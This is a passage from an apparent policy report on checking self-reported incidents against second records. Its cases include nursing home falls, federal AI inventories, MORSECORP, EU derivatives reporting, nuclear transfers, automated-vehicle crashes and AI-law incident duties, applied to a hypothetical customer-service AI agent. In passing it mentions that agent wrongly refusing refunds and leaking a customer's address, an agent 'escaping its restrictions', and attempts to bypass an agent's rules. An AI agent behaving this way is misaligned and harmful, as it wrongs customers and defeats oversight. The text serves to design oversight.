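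For-profit homes omitted a larger share of falls than other homes, but the share varied more by location than by ownership. Rural homes omitted 31 percent of falls and other homes 48 percent, and the share ranged from 21 percent in South Dakota to 64 percent in Washington, DC. Star ratings barely predicted reporting, since five-star homes omitted 45 percent and one-star homes 43 percent. The inspectors compared one characteristic at a time, so some of these gaps may have the same cause. The average home had only three or four matched falls, too few to judge most homes individually.

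### The home health study and the question of intent

Two years earlier, HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) found that agencies caring for patients in their own homes had not reported 55 percent of falls.

| | Nursing homes | Home health agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2022 to June 2023 | July 2020 to June 2021 |
| Matched falls | 42,236 | 39,900 |
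| Time window | Discharge within 1 day of hospital admission | Assessment completed up to 7 days after admission, or transfer dated within 4 days of it |
| Unreported, all | 43% | 55% |
| Unreported, for-profit | 45% | 56% |
| Unreported, nonprofit | 39% | 52% |
| Unreported, government-owned | 33% | 38% |

The inspectors set a wider window for home health agencies to give them time to learn that a patient was in hospital. Delays in learning about falls may also explain some of the extra omissions, because a nursing home has staff in the building when a resident falls, while a visiting nurse may hear about a fall days later, or never. As with nursing homes, the agencies with the lowest published fall rates were less likely to report falls. Agencies also omitted more falls among Black, Hispanic and Asian patients than among white patients, so the published rates may understate the harm to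 those groups more.

The 55 percent probably understates the problem, because it covers only falls for which the inspectors found an assessment. HHS OIG found no assessment for many other patients who were hospitalized after a fall. An agency that files nothing can therefore look better in a matching study than one that files an incomplete form. An overseer should count events with no matching report separately and ask about them too.

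Neither study looked into why the falls were missing. The nursing home count includes falls that a home recorded but described as causing minor injury or none. A nurse who sends a resident to hospital with a sore wrist may not find out that it was broken. CMS expects the home to correct the form once it knows, but failing to do so is different from hiding a fall. The one-day window could also have included a few residents who left the nursing home and fell at their own homes later that day.

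The home health figures are another reason not to assume deceit. Agencies omitted more than half of the falls, even though they had little to gain from doing so at the time. The study covers falls only up to June 2021, and CMS first published the agencies' fall rates in April 2022. Even then, the rates affected neither the agencies' star ratings nor their payments. Poor routines could explain the omissions at least as well as lying. However, for-profit organizations omitted the most in both studies, which fits a financial motive but could also reflect differences in their staff or patients.

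CMS accepted the findings and is revising its measure to also use hospital bills. After that change, omitting a fall should do less to improve a home's rate. CMS has also set up audits that compare assessments with the homes' medical records. Because the homes write those records too, the audits can catch falls that staff recorded there and left off the assessment, but not falls that nobody at the home wrote down. HHS OIG lists both of its 2025 recommendations as unimplemented and expects an update in January 2027.

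### Matching the incidents of an AI agent

In the hypothetical case of the retailer's customer-service agent, the regulator could match the incident lists from A, B and C by each conversation's time and identifier to determine whether A's two incidents are among B's nine. But all three companies have a stake in the result, so the regulator would do better with a record from an outside source.

Suppose C has to log every refund its agent wrongly refuses. Some of the affected customers will have disputed the charge with their card company, which keeps its own records. The regulator can match these records to C's log by order number. If the card company sided with ten customers whom the agent had turned down, and only two of those orders appear in C's log, C's unreported share is 80 percent. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the regulator can now ask C about the eight missing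 orders.

Matching can find only events that leave a second record. This seriously limits its use for AI systems, because many of their failures leave no second record comparable to a hospital bill. If the agent gave one customer another customer's address, for example, the card company would have no record of it. Estimating how many events neither party recorded requires further statistical assumptions.

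### Checking government AI inventories

US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, with some exceptions. These inventories are self-reports, and reviewers have checked several against other evidence.

Each year, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) asks staff to describe the AI uses they are responsible for. For its May 2026 report, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, the department's Office of Inspector General checked the 82 uses listed as operational in USDA's 2024 inventory against the department's security register. USDA rules require every IT system to have an authorization to operate, a senior official's formal decision to let the system run and accept the risks. The inspectors found that 73 of the 82 uses had no authorization and were absent from the register. Two of the nine authorized uses lacked required documents.

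The inspectors started with the self-report and looked for gaps in the other record, the reverse of the falls studies, so all 73 were uses that the department had disclosed. Nobody had formally accepted the risk of running them, though some may have been secure. To find AI uses missing from the inventory, the inspectors would have had to start with another source, such as purchase records or network traffic. USDA OIG concluded that it couldn't verify that the inventory was complete because the department relied entirely on self-reporting, which the inspectors warned can create "a false sense of security". The department agreed to introduce a checklist for IT purchases that would identify new AI and confirm that it was in the inventory.

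Purchase records might have helped reveal a gap in the SBA's inventory. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot project for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. Contracting documents show that in January the SBA had signed a $300,000 deal with the data company Palantir for an "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". Bracken doesn't say outright that this is the same project, but anyone comparing the contracts with the inventory would have had a reason to ask.

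The SBA's managers also told the inspectors that the pilot wasn't "high-impact", the federal label for AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services. The inspector general disagreed, because the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The two sides agree on what the model does, so more records wouldn't settle how to classify it.

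#### What the tax agency left out

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, whose internal inventory listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025. The auditors found at least one quality problem in 62 of these entries. More than a quarter of all the uses, for example, had no stated benefit. The auditors also read documents and interviewed officials to look for missing uses, and found that the IRS had left out AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, and several tools that helped criminal investigators gather information online.

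IRS officials told GAO that they hadn't known ID.me was using AI. A deployer can therefore honestly submit an inventory that omits part of its own system because a supplier never mentioned it. Other omissions also had innocent explanations. Some officials knew about the inventory but didn't realize it covered contractors' AI. Criminal investigators found the 2024 instructions unclear, and said they might also have left tools out to avoid revealing information to people outside law enforcement.

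Timing caused further gaps. The IRS began work on a tool for detecting insider threats in November 2022 but didn't add it to the inventory until June 2025. An overseer matching the inventory against project records in 2024 would have counted the tool as an omission. Rule changes could also create gaps, since agencies had to list all regression models, even simple ones, in 2023 but not in 2024.

GAO's list of omissions is probably incomplete. As of May 2025, the IRS had not searched its existing contracts for AI, and procurement officials warned that a contract may describe the result the agency wants without mentioning AI. The inventory did include contract-management software with AI-assisted search, and GAO suggested using it to look for AI in those contracts.

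Even a complete inventory wouldn't show that the safeguards worked. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, September 2026) reports on a review by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. IRS managers and data scientists told the inspectors that they had checked the quality of the data behind their AI, but the inspectors found no testing documents for four of the five high-impact uses. The staff may well have done the checks, but an overseer can't rely on undocumented checks as evidence that the safeguards worked.

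#### No mention of AI in the safety reports

Health staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) can use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, with patients' information. For *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), inspectors from the VA's Office of Inspector General examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and classified 79 as clinical, most of them for writing notes. They then searched the patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for mentions of AI and found none.

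This is very weak evidence that the tools had caused no harm. The system had no category for AI, and VA couldn't identify which medical records AI had helped write. A doctor who found a mistake in a patient's notes might not know that a chat tool had made it, and a safety manager might file the incident by what happened to the patient, without mentioning the tool. VA OIG cites a study that found a hallucination rate of 1.5 percent in AI-written clinical documentation, with 44 percent of those hallucinations serious enough that they might affect diagnosis or treatment. At a similar rate, some errors probably entered veterans' records, though VA couldn't measure how often staff used the tools for clinical work.

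VA's health service and the Defense Health Agency jointly use and control the reporting system. VA's patient safety centre asked the agency in 2025 to add AI to the list of causes, but the two had reached no formal decision when the inspectors raised the problem. VA then planned to work with the agency on a new category. When a co-operator reports zero AI incidents, an overseer should first ask to see the reporting form, because it may have nowhere to record them.

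VA classified Ambient AI Scribe, which drafts notes from appointment audio, as high-impact and required testing and monitoring. It did not classify its chat tools that way or apply the same safeguards to them, although staff used the tools for much the same work. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but VA OIG rejected the comparison because chat tools generate new text instead of finding existing pages.

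None of these reviews can provide a general error rate for AI self-reports, because the reviewers didn't choose their cases at random. Members of Congress asked GAO to examine the IRS, and USDA OIG picked eight uses that looked high-impact to test whether the department had assessed them properly. An earlier, broader GAO review of 20 agencies' inventories found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI, so inventories can also overcount AI uses.

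### MORSECORP's cybersecurity score

A discrepancy is much stronger evidence of misreporting if the reporter knew about it and left the report unchanged, as happened at MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The company had to score its own cybersecurity against a list of federal requirements and post the result in a Department of Defense database. In January 2021 it posted a score of 104, on a scale from -203 to 110.

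In May 2022 MORSECORP hired a consultant to look for gaps in its security. On July 27 the consultant told the company that its score was -142. Only about 22 percent of the required safeguards were fully in place.

MORSECORP left the score of 104 in the database for more than ten months after that. In January 2023 a whistleblower, Kevin Berich, sued the company under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The government served a subpoena in March, and MORSECORP corrected its score in June by posting a third-party score of 57. It posted 82 in October and reached 110 in May 2024.

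In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025), MORSECORP admitted the facts about its scores and agreed to pay $4.6 million. It also admitted that it hadn't fully implemented the required safeguards between January 2018 and February 2023, and that until January 2021 it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems. For more than four years it used an outside company to host its e-mail without making sure the host met federal security requirements. An overseer reading MORSECORP's self-report would also have needed to check the host's safeguards.

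In the agreement, the government contends that MORSECORP's claims for payment were false or fraudulent, but the company does not admit this. It admitted that from July 2022 it had a much lower score from its own consultant and did not update the database. The admitted facts do not establish whether anyone at MORSECORP knew in January 2021 that the score of 104 was wrong.

Record matching would probably not have caught this, because the Department of Defense had only MORSECORP's score. MORSECORP and the consultant it had hired had the second score. The case began with Berich's lawsuit, and his share of the settlement was $851,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. An overseer that doesn't want to depend on whistleblowers could require outside assessors to send their results to it and to the client at the same time.

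## What happens when both parties must report the same event

MORSECORP's case depended on a second score that the government never received. Some regulators avoid this problem with two-sided reporting, which requires both parties to an event to report it separately. The overseer decides what goes into both reports, whereas an overseer who checks nursing home forms against hospital bills is limited to what the bills contain. Two-sided reporting also lets the overseer ask about events that would otherwise leave no second record. The drawback is that both parties know they are writing for the overseer, and they may talk to each other first.

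### Derivatives trades in the European Union

The European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) covers derivatives, which are contracts, such as interest-rate swaps, whose value depends on another price or rate. When two EU banks agree a swap, each must report it within one business day to a trade repository, a company that collects the reports and passes them to the authorities. But when a bank trades with a small non-financial company, the bank reports for both sides. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) oversees the system, which has 184,000 reporting parties according to ESMA's slides on its 2025 data.

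The EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 10 June 2022 sets out how repositories pair the reports. A repository that receives one bank's report checks whether it also holds the other's. If it doesn't, it sends the trade's unique identifier and the codes of the two parties to every other repository. Once it finds the other report, the two repositories exchange the details and compare them field by field. Within an hour of finishing, they tell whoever submitted the reports which fields differ. They try again every working day until the reports match or 30 days have passed since the trade ended.

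A match does not require two identical reports. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2022) lists what each field must satisfy, for example:

| Field | What counts as a match |
|---|---|
| Trade identifier | Identical |
| Direction (buyer or seller) | Opposite |
| Currency of the contract | Identical |
| Size of the contract | Small difference allowed |
| Current value | Small difference allowed |
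| Time of the report | Not compared |

For example, when both parties report a trade's current value using market prices, each figure must lie within 2.5 percent of the midpoint between them (Perrott, 2026, *When Do Validations Kick In For Certain EMIR Refit Fields?*). Reports of $50 and $52 match because their midpoint is $51, which allows values from $49.73 to $52.28, but reports of $50 and $70 are too far apart. The repositories only began comparing this field and 60 others in April 2026, because the Commission had given firms two extra years to avoid a large number of mismatches at the start.

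#### How often the two sides agree

In mid-2024, about 30 percent of the open-trade records that should have had a partner had none. By the end of 2025, the share was 10 to 12 percent, according to ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026). Some of that drop probably came from firms getting used to a reporting format introduced in 2024, so the mid-2024 share was unusually high.

An unpaired share of 10 percent is also hard to interpret, because it can reflect different rates of faulty reporting. In a set of 100 records, 90 might form 45 pairs and 10 have no partner. If the other party failed to report in all ten cases, there were 55 trades, and 18 percent of them lack a report. If both parties reported but typed different identifiers, the ten records describe only five trades, and 10 percent of the 50 trades have mismatched identifiers. Trades that neither party reports don't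 appear in the calculation.

Pairing shows only that both parties reported the trade. They can still disagree about its terms, and ESMA's report gives no rate for such disagreements under EMIR. FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* gives an older figure. Only 40 percent of reported swaps matched properly, which was thought to be the first official rate ESMA had disclosed. The rules have changed too much since then to compare that figure with today's pairing rate.

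The gap between pairing and agreement is clearer in a sister regime for securities lending and similar deals. ESMA found that about 28 percent of those records were unpaired in late 2025, but around 65 percent had mismatched details of the collateral, the assets one party pledges to the other. Collateral changes during the life of a deal, and the two parties may record those changes at different times. Two AI companies could similarly agree that an agent failed on Tuesday but disagree about what it did, how long it ran and whom it affected.

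#### Who is wrong, and who finds out

ESMA's *Data quality dashboard for EMIR* (2025) classes an unpaired or mismatched report as misreporting by one of the two parties, but cannot identify which one. One party may have failed to report, the other may have reported a trade that had already ended, or one may have listed each trade while the other reported a combined position. ESMA found that even clearing houses, the large and sophisticated firms that stand between buyers and sellers, often report inconsistently with their own members. Their mistakes spread because other firms rely on them for identifiers and valuations.

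ESMA follows up on only some mismatches, sending national authorities detailed data about firms responsible for at least 1 percent of all incorrect reports in the EU. In the latest round, it asked 18 national authorities to contact 86 reporting entities about 228 problems of all kinds, including mismatches. For mismatches, the authorities may have to question both parties, sometimes in two countries. After a year, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half in 149 of the 228 cases. ESMA credits the follow-up for much of this improvement, which is plausible, but there was no comparison group of firms that weren't contacted.

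Fines seem to play a small part in getting reports corrected. National authorities imposed two sanctions or other measures for EMIR reporting breaches in 2024, with fines totalling €90,000. Most of the pressure probably comes from the daily list of differences and occasional calls from supervisors.

#### Whether the second report is worth its cost

Firms complain more about the cost of resolving mismatches than about the cost of sending the reports. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) identifies two-sided reporting as one of the three largest sources of cost in EU transaction reporting, and the largest for non-financial companies. A consultant's study for ESMA concluded that reconciling reports gives supervisors too little benefit where the two reports largely duplicate each other.

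ESMA nevertheless rejected a full move to one report per trade. It wants to keep two independent sources so that authorities can check whether reports are consistent and find gaps. As a compromise, it would make the financial party report for both sides of any trade with a non-financial company, whatever that company's size. Non-financial companies are about 55 percent of the reporting entities but account for less than 10 percent of reported trades, so the change would relieve many firms of reporting while affecting few trades. ESMA would decide later who reports when two financial firms trade, and might let both continue to report.

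Letting the bank report both sides of a trade is a sensible compromise for a manufacturer that hedges its fuel costs twice a year. But the authorities would then receive both reports from the bank, and the reports would match even if the bank was wrong. ESMA acknowledges that internal checks at both companies will matter more when supervisors rely on one party's data. It would also keep a separate rule requiring the parties to compare their portfolios, so the manufacturer could still notice an error, but the regulator would no longer see the disagreement directly.

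The equivalent for AI systems would be a developer filing its customers' incident reports for them. This would save small customers a lot of work, but it would also remove customers' reports as a check on the developer.

### Shipments of nuclear material

When one country ships uranium to another, each side reports the transfer to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency then tries to link each shipment to a receipt, which it calls transit matching, and uses the results when it judges whether a country has accounted for its material. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and two contractors, puts the IAEA's intake at about 900,000 transaction reports a year, some 500,000 of them for domestic and foreign transfers.

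US rules require a report on a transfer of nuclear material to identify the batch, the date, the shipper and the recipient. These details allow the IAEA to find the other party's report of the same transfer. The two reported amounts may differ innocently because the sites weigh and sample the material with different instruments. Accountants call this gap a shipper-receiver difference.

The usual approach is to compare the difference between the shipper's and receiver's measurements with the uncertainty of both, since some materials are much harder to measure than others and no fixed percentage would work as a tolerance. If the two measurements have standard errors of σ₁ and σ₂, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(σ₁² + σ₂²). By a common rule of thumb, a difference of more than twice that amount is significant.

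Suppose a shipper declares 10,000 grams and the receiver measures 9,970, each with a standard error of 20 grams. The standard error of the difference is about 28 grams, so a gap of 30 grams is unremarkable. If the next nine shipments also arrive 30 grams short, the total gap is 300 grams, but the standard error of the total is only about 89 grams. The total shortfall is unlikely to be chance, even though no single shipment stands out. One of the scales may be slightly off, or someone may be removing a little each time. An overseer of an AI system should likewise add up small discrepancies over several months, especially if they always favour the same company.

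US rules also show how two reports can come from a single source. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a company that receives nuclear material from abroad fills in both the supplier's and the receiver's parts of the American form. The IAEA still gets an independent account if the exporting country sends its own report, but anyone who sees only the American form has just the receiving company's account.

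For exports, the NRC requires the American shipper to complete the receiver's part of the form only if someone has found a significant difference. A blank there could therefore mean either that no one found a significant difference or that no one checked. The same ambiguity arises when an auditor asks for a reply only in case of disagreement and receives none.

### Debts between US federal agencies

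US federal agencies buy a great deal from one another. If the Department of Defense owes another agency $10 million for services, Defense should record a $10 million debt and the other agency should record that it is owed $10 million. The Treasury needs the two entries to cancel out when it combines the accounts, because the government as a whole can't owe itself money. If the other agency has recorded only $7 million, $3 million of the debt won't cancel.

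For balances between federal agencies, each agency records a code identifying the other, and the Treasury compares the two sides every quarter. The accounts still don't reconcile. In its audit for fiscal year 2025, GAO again listed the government's inability to account for activity and balances between federal entities as one of three major impediments to giving an audit opinion.

The agencies belong to the same government, make no profit from a mismatch, and have had years to fix the problem. Frequent disagreement between separate AI companies, which use different software and have never agreed on definitions, would therefore be poor evidence that anyone was lying.

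Comparing totals makes the problem harder to solve, because a $3 million gap could be one unrecorded bill, or a $50 million error in one direction and a $47 million error in the other. Two totals can also agree by accident. The Treasury's G-Invoicing system has the buyer and seller work from the same electronic order, so each payment can be traced to something both have approved. An AI regulator that asked only for quarterly incident totals would have the same trouble. In the invented case, even if A, B and C had all reported four incidents, they could have meant twelve different ones.

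### Crashes involving automated vehicles

The closest thing to two-sided reporting for AI systems in the United States is for road crashes. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has used its Standing General Order to require named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. One company may build the car, another may make the driving software, and a third may run the taxi service, so more than one of them may have to report the same crash.

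NHTSA warns users of its public data that several reports can describe one crash, and that a company may file updated versions of its report. Each report has its own number and version, and a "Same Incident ID" field groups reports that appear to concern the same event. The grouping happens after the reports arrive, whereas under EMIR the parties are supposed to share an identifier when they report.

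The field is mainly useful for removing duplicates, so that nobody counts one crash twice. The public data don't include an agreement rate, and no systematic comparison of the paired reports appears to have been published. Removing the duplicates discards the second account. A researcher could instead compare the reports in each group on speed, injuries and whether the system was on. The reports also state how the company learned of the crash, such as from the vehicle's own data, a customer's claim, the police or the media. If the carmaker and the software developer both relied on the same police report, their agreement adds little evidence. NHTSA could do this comparison better than an outsider, because companies can withhold some details from the public as confidential, including the written description of the crash.

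A second report may be missing because one party doesn't know about the event. For example, a manufacturer whose cars send it no data may learn of a crash only if somebody files a claim.

### Incident reports under AI laws

The EU's AI Act comes closer to two-sided reporting than the new state laws in the US, but it doesn't give the authority two independent accounts. The laws work as follows:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Second account |
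|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, after a serious incident; the deployer must also inform the authority | Provider: usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for widespread harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, but the deployer informs the provider first |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not required, though members of the public may report |
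| New York's RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models | 72 hours | Not required |

Suppose a hospital uses a high-risk AI system to decide which emergency patients to see first, and a patient dies after the system ranks the case as minor. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the hospital, as deployer, must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Under Article 73, the provider must report to the authority once it has established that the system caused the death or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry.

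Telling the provider first makes sense for safety, because the provider may need to warn other hospitals that afternoon. But the hospital and the provider have then already spoken before the authority hears from either, so the provider's report may repeat what the hospital told it, and the hospital's may repeat the provider's explanation of the cause. The Act also doesn't require the deployer to fill in the same fields as the provider, or the authority to compare the two accounts.

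If the system runs on one of the most capable general-purpose models, a third account could go to a different office, because Article 55 separately requires the model's developer to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The hospital may know that a patient died, while the developer may know that the model behaved oddly. Without a common identifier, the two offices could each have part of the information and not realize that the reports describe the same event.

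The duties take effect on different dates. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 for Article 73 and for the rules on most high-risk systems, including those used in emergency triage, and 2 August 2027 for the rules on high-risk systems built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for these two groups, including the deployer's duty in Article 26, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The proposal did not change the date for Article 73, but that article will cover few systems until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply.

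SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require the developer to report incidents, but neither requires a cloud host or a business customer to report the same incident, even though they may be the only ones who saw it happen. California's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public, so a customer or an employee can voluntarily provide a second account.

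When a developer reports one incident to both states, both reports come from the same source, but comparing them could still be useful. A developer might tell New York on the third day that an agent had escaped its restrictions, then tell California on the fifteenth day that the agent had followed a badly written instruction. The developer may simply have learned more in between, but either state could ask what changed. Comparing the reports would not reveal anything the developer had left out of both.

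### A two-sided rule for the refund agent

To have B and C report the agent's failures separately from now on, the regulator in the invented case would first need to choose a shared identifier. If C creates a number only when it decides to report an incident, B will never receive numbers for the incidents C leaves out. It would be better for the system to assign a number automatically to every conversation, before anyone knows whether it will go wrong. Both B and C must log that number, and neither should be able to change it afterwards.

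Next, the regulator should replace the word "incident" with events that both companies can recognize, such as "every conversation in which a filter blocked a message" or "every request to stop the agent." B and C can then report the same few facts about each event. Account numbers should match exactly, and times could differ by a minute. A stop request should appear as sent in C's report and as received in B's, just as one party to a trade reports buying and the other reports selling. Free-text descriptions are useful to human readers but poorly suited to automatic matching. For this reason, ESMA wants to relax the matching of one EMIR field, the name of an index.

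Some events will still be visible to only one party. B can't tell that C's agent quoted the wrong refund policy if the conversation looked normal. The regulator should list in advance which events each party can see, and expect two reports only for those both can see.

B and C should each submit their facts directly from their own logs before they discuss the cause. This need not delay an urgent warning. C can tell B immediately that conversation 4417 exposed a customer's address and that B should check other accounts, and both can still file their own times and actions that day. If B runs the reporting portal for both, or fills in C's form as a service, the regulator effectively has only one independent report.

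A company under pressure to resolve mismatches can simply copy the other company's figure, which would increase agreement without making either report more accurate. Field studies would have to show how reporters adapt to being compared, but the regulator can protect itself from the start by keeping the first version of every report and requiring a reason and a supporting log entry for each later change. If C keeps changing its stop times to match B's and never produces a log entry, C probably has no log entry that supports the changes.

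## Field studies of reporters who know they may be cross-checked

A company that knows an overseer will compare its report with someone else's may report more accurately, or it may move the misreporting to something the overseer can't compare. Economists have found both responses among taxpayers and polluters. Their work also offers a way to tell evasion from honest error, by checking whether the gap between two records grows when the reporter has more to gain from misreporting. The studies of unreported falls could not make this distinction.

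### Missing imports and the tax rate

Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China in 1998 with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. Importers owed China a tariff and value-added tax that together averaged 36 percent, so they had a reason to understate their imports. Fisman and Wei made the comparison afterwards, so the importers were not reacting to a cross-check, but anyone running a cross-check can use the same method.

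For each of 1,663 products, Fisman and Wei took the logarithm of Hong Kong's figure minus the logarithm of China's, and fitted this equation:

gap = α + β × tax rate + error

α is the part of the gap that all products share, and β is how fast the gap grows with the tax. They estimated β at 2.93, so the ratio of Hong Kong's figure to China's rose by about 3 percent with each extra percentage point of tax. If both recorded $100 for a product taxed at 30 percent, and Hong Kong also recorded $100 for a similar product taxed at 40 percent, China would record about $75 for the second product.

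The average gap would have been a misleading measure of evasion. For the average product, China recorded more imports than Hong Kong recorded direct exports, which looks like the opposite of evasion. This is probably because Chinese customs wrongly counted some goods that came through Hong Kong from Taiwan and elsewhere as Hong Kong's own. But the same tax applied wherever the goods came from, so nobody had a tax reason to make this mistake more often for highly taxed products. If customs overstated every product's imports by 20 percent, α would fall and β would stay the same. This kind of error can therefore explain a constant gap but not one that rises with the tax, for which evasion is the obvious explanation.

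Furniture data suggest that high tax rates themselves widen the gap, not that highly taxed products happen to be harder to measure. In 1996 the highest and lowest tax rates within narrow classes of furniture were 20 percentage points apart on average, and the gap was 64 percent higher for the products with the highest rates. After China made the rates uniform in 1997, that difference shrank to about 3 percent, though the furniture was presumably no easier to measure than before. Fisman and Wei also found that the tax rate had no effect on the gap for products that were fully exempt from tariffs.

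Importers mostly seem to have declared goods under the wrong name or at too low a price. The gap was larger when similar products carried a lower tax, as expected if importers were passing off one product as another. The shortfall in total quantities did not grow significantly with the tax rate, so an overseer who compared only quantities would have found little wrong.

The tax rate explained only a small part of the variation between products. The method can show that evasion is going on, but a large gap for one product doesn't prove that its importers cheated.

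An AI regulator could apply the same test to different kinds of event. Suppose B's filter is on, both B and C log every message it blocks, and C faces different consequences depending on what the filter blocked:

| What the filter blocked | Consequence for C | B's log | C's report if its log loses entries at random | C's report if it hides costly entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive language | None | 200 | 160 | 190 |
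| Attempts to bypass the agent's rules | Written explanation | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Customers' personal data | Possible fine | 50 | 40 | 15 |

If C's log loses entries at random, a fifth of the events are missing from every row, and the regulator should ask C's engineers about the software. If C hides costly entries, the missing share rises from 5 to 30 to 70 percent, and the regulator should ask who decides what goes into the report. The comparison is reasonably fair because the same software records all three kinds of event. It would be much weaker if C's staff judged each case by hand, since serious cases may take longer to classify and miss the deadline. The regulator could then change the penalty for one kind of event, as China did by accident with furniture, and see whether the gap changes too.

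### Ecuadorian firms and the costs nobody could check

Firms in Ecuador that want to deduct their purchases for value-added tax must list how much they bought from each supplier. The tax authority can add up these lists to estimate a supplier's sales, and it also has records from banks, card companies and customs. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied what happened when the authority first used this information on a large scale. Among about 88,500 firms, 24 percent of filings declared less revenue than other parties had reported. In 2011 and 2012 the authority e-mailed nearly 8,000 notices asking firms with such discrepancies to amend their returns for 2008, 2009 or 2010. Those years were over, so the firms could change only what they reported.

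Most firms did nothing. Some of the e-mails never arrived, and by law the authority could not prosecute a firm for failing to amend unless it had delivered the notice by hand, which was too expensive. Firms with large discrepancies were no more likely to respond than firms with small ones.

The firms that did respond paid close attention to what the authority already knew:

| | 2008 returns | 2009 and 2010 returns |
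|---|---|---|
| Did the notice state the revenue that others had reported? | No | Yes |
| Notified firms that amended | 19% | 11% and 16% |
| Amending firms that matched the authority's figure exactly | 6% | 39% and 35% |
| Revenue added per dollar of discrepancy, by firms that added any | 36 cents | 93 cents |

The authority's figure was usually too low because it left out most cash sales, so firms that reported exactly that figure were probably still hiding some revenue. Stating the figure encouraged firms to agree with it, as it does in an auditor's positive request. When the authority withheld the figure, it collected less per firm but learned more about which firms were still misreporting.

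The authority gained little tax because firms also raised their reported costs, by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. A firm with a $100,000 discrepancy would typically add about $93,000 in revenue and $89,000 in costs, so its taxable profit would rise by less than $4,000. If every firm in the 2009 and 2010 rounds had accepted the authority's figure and left its reported costs unchanged, the authority would have collected another $193 million. All three rounds of notices together brought in about $2 million.

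Other parties' records covered only part of a firm's costs, so the authority couldn't tell an invented cost from a forgotten one without a full audit. Firms most often changed the line for "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify.

Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the new costs were probably fake, which seems right. The firms do not appear to have been simply correcting honest mistakes, because 28 percent of those notified had originally declared no revenue, which is hard to do by accident with sales in the tens of thousands of dollars. If firms had forgotten a whole part of their business, its profit rate should also have resembled the rate they had already declared, but the two were unrelated. Some of the added costs may have been real, since 26 percent of filings had declared lower costs than other parties reported, perhaps to make the firm look small.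 Carrillo and colleagues cite similar findings from the United States and Armenia, and a study in the Philippines where a crackdown on one way of avoiding customs duty pushed importers towards another.

An AI company could do the same with an incident rate. Suppose C reports 4 incidents in 40,000 conversations, and the regulator uses B's records to show there were 8. C then files a new report with 8 incidents in 80,000 conversations, saying it had left out its mobile app, and the rate stays the same. C's explanation may be true. An overseer who relies on a ratio needs to check both numbers, and the regulator can check the number of conversations by asking B how many its servers handled.

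### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. They assigned about half of 473 plants at random to a new system:

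| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | None that auditors expected | Unannounced checks on 20 percent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from independent engineering colleges did the repeat checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Late in the second year, they also checked some plants audited under the usual system, without warning the auditors.

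Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their chimney smoke, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors reported that 73 percent of plants were just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, while the colleges found 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

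The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent, but some remained. Auditors still placed 39 percent of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

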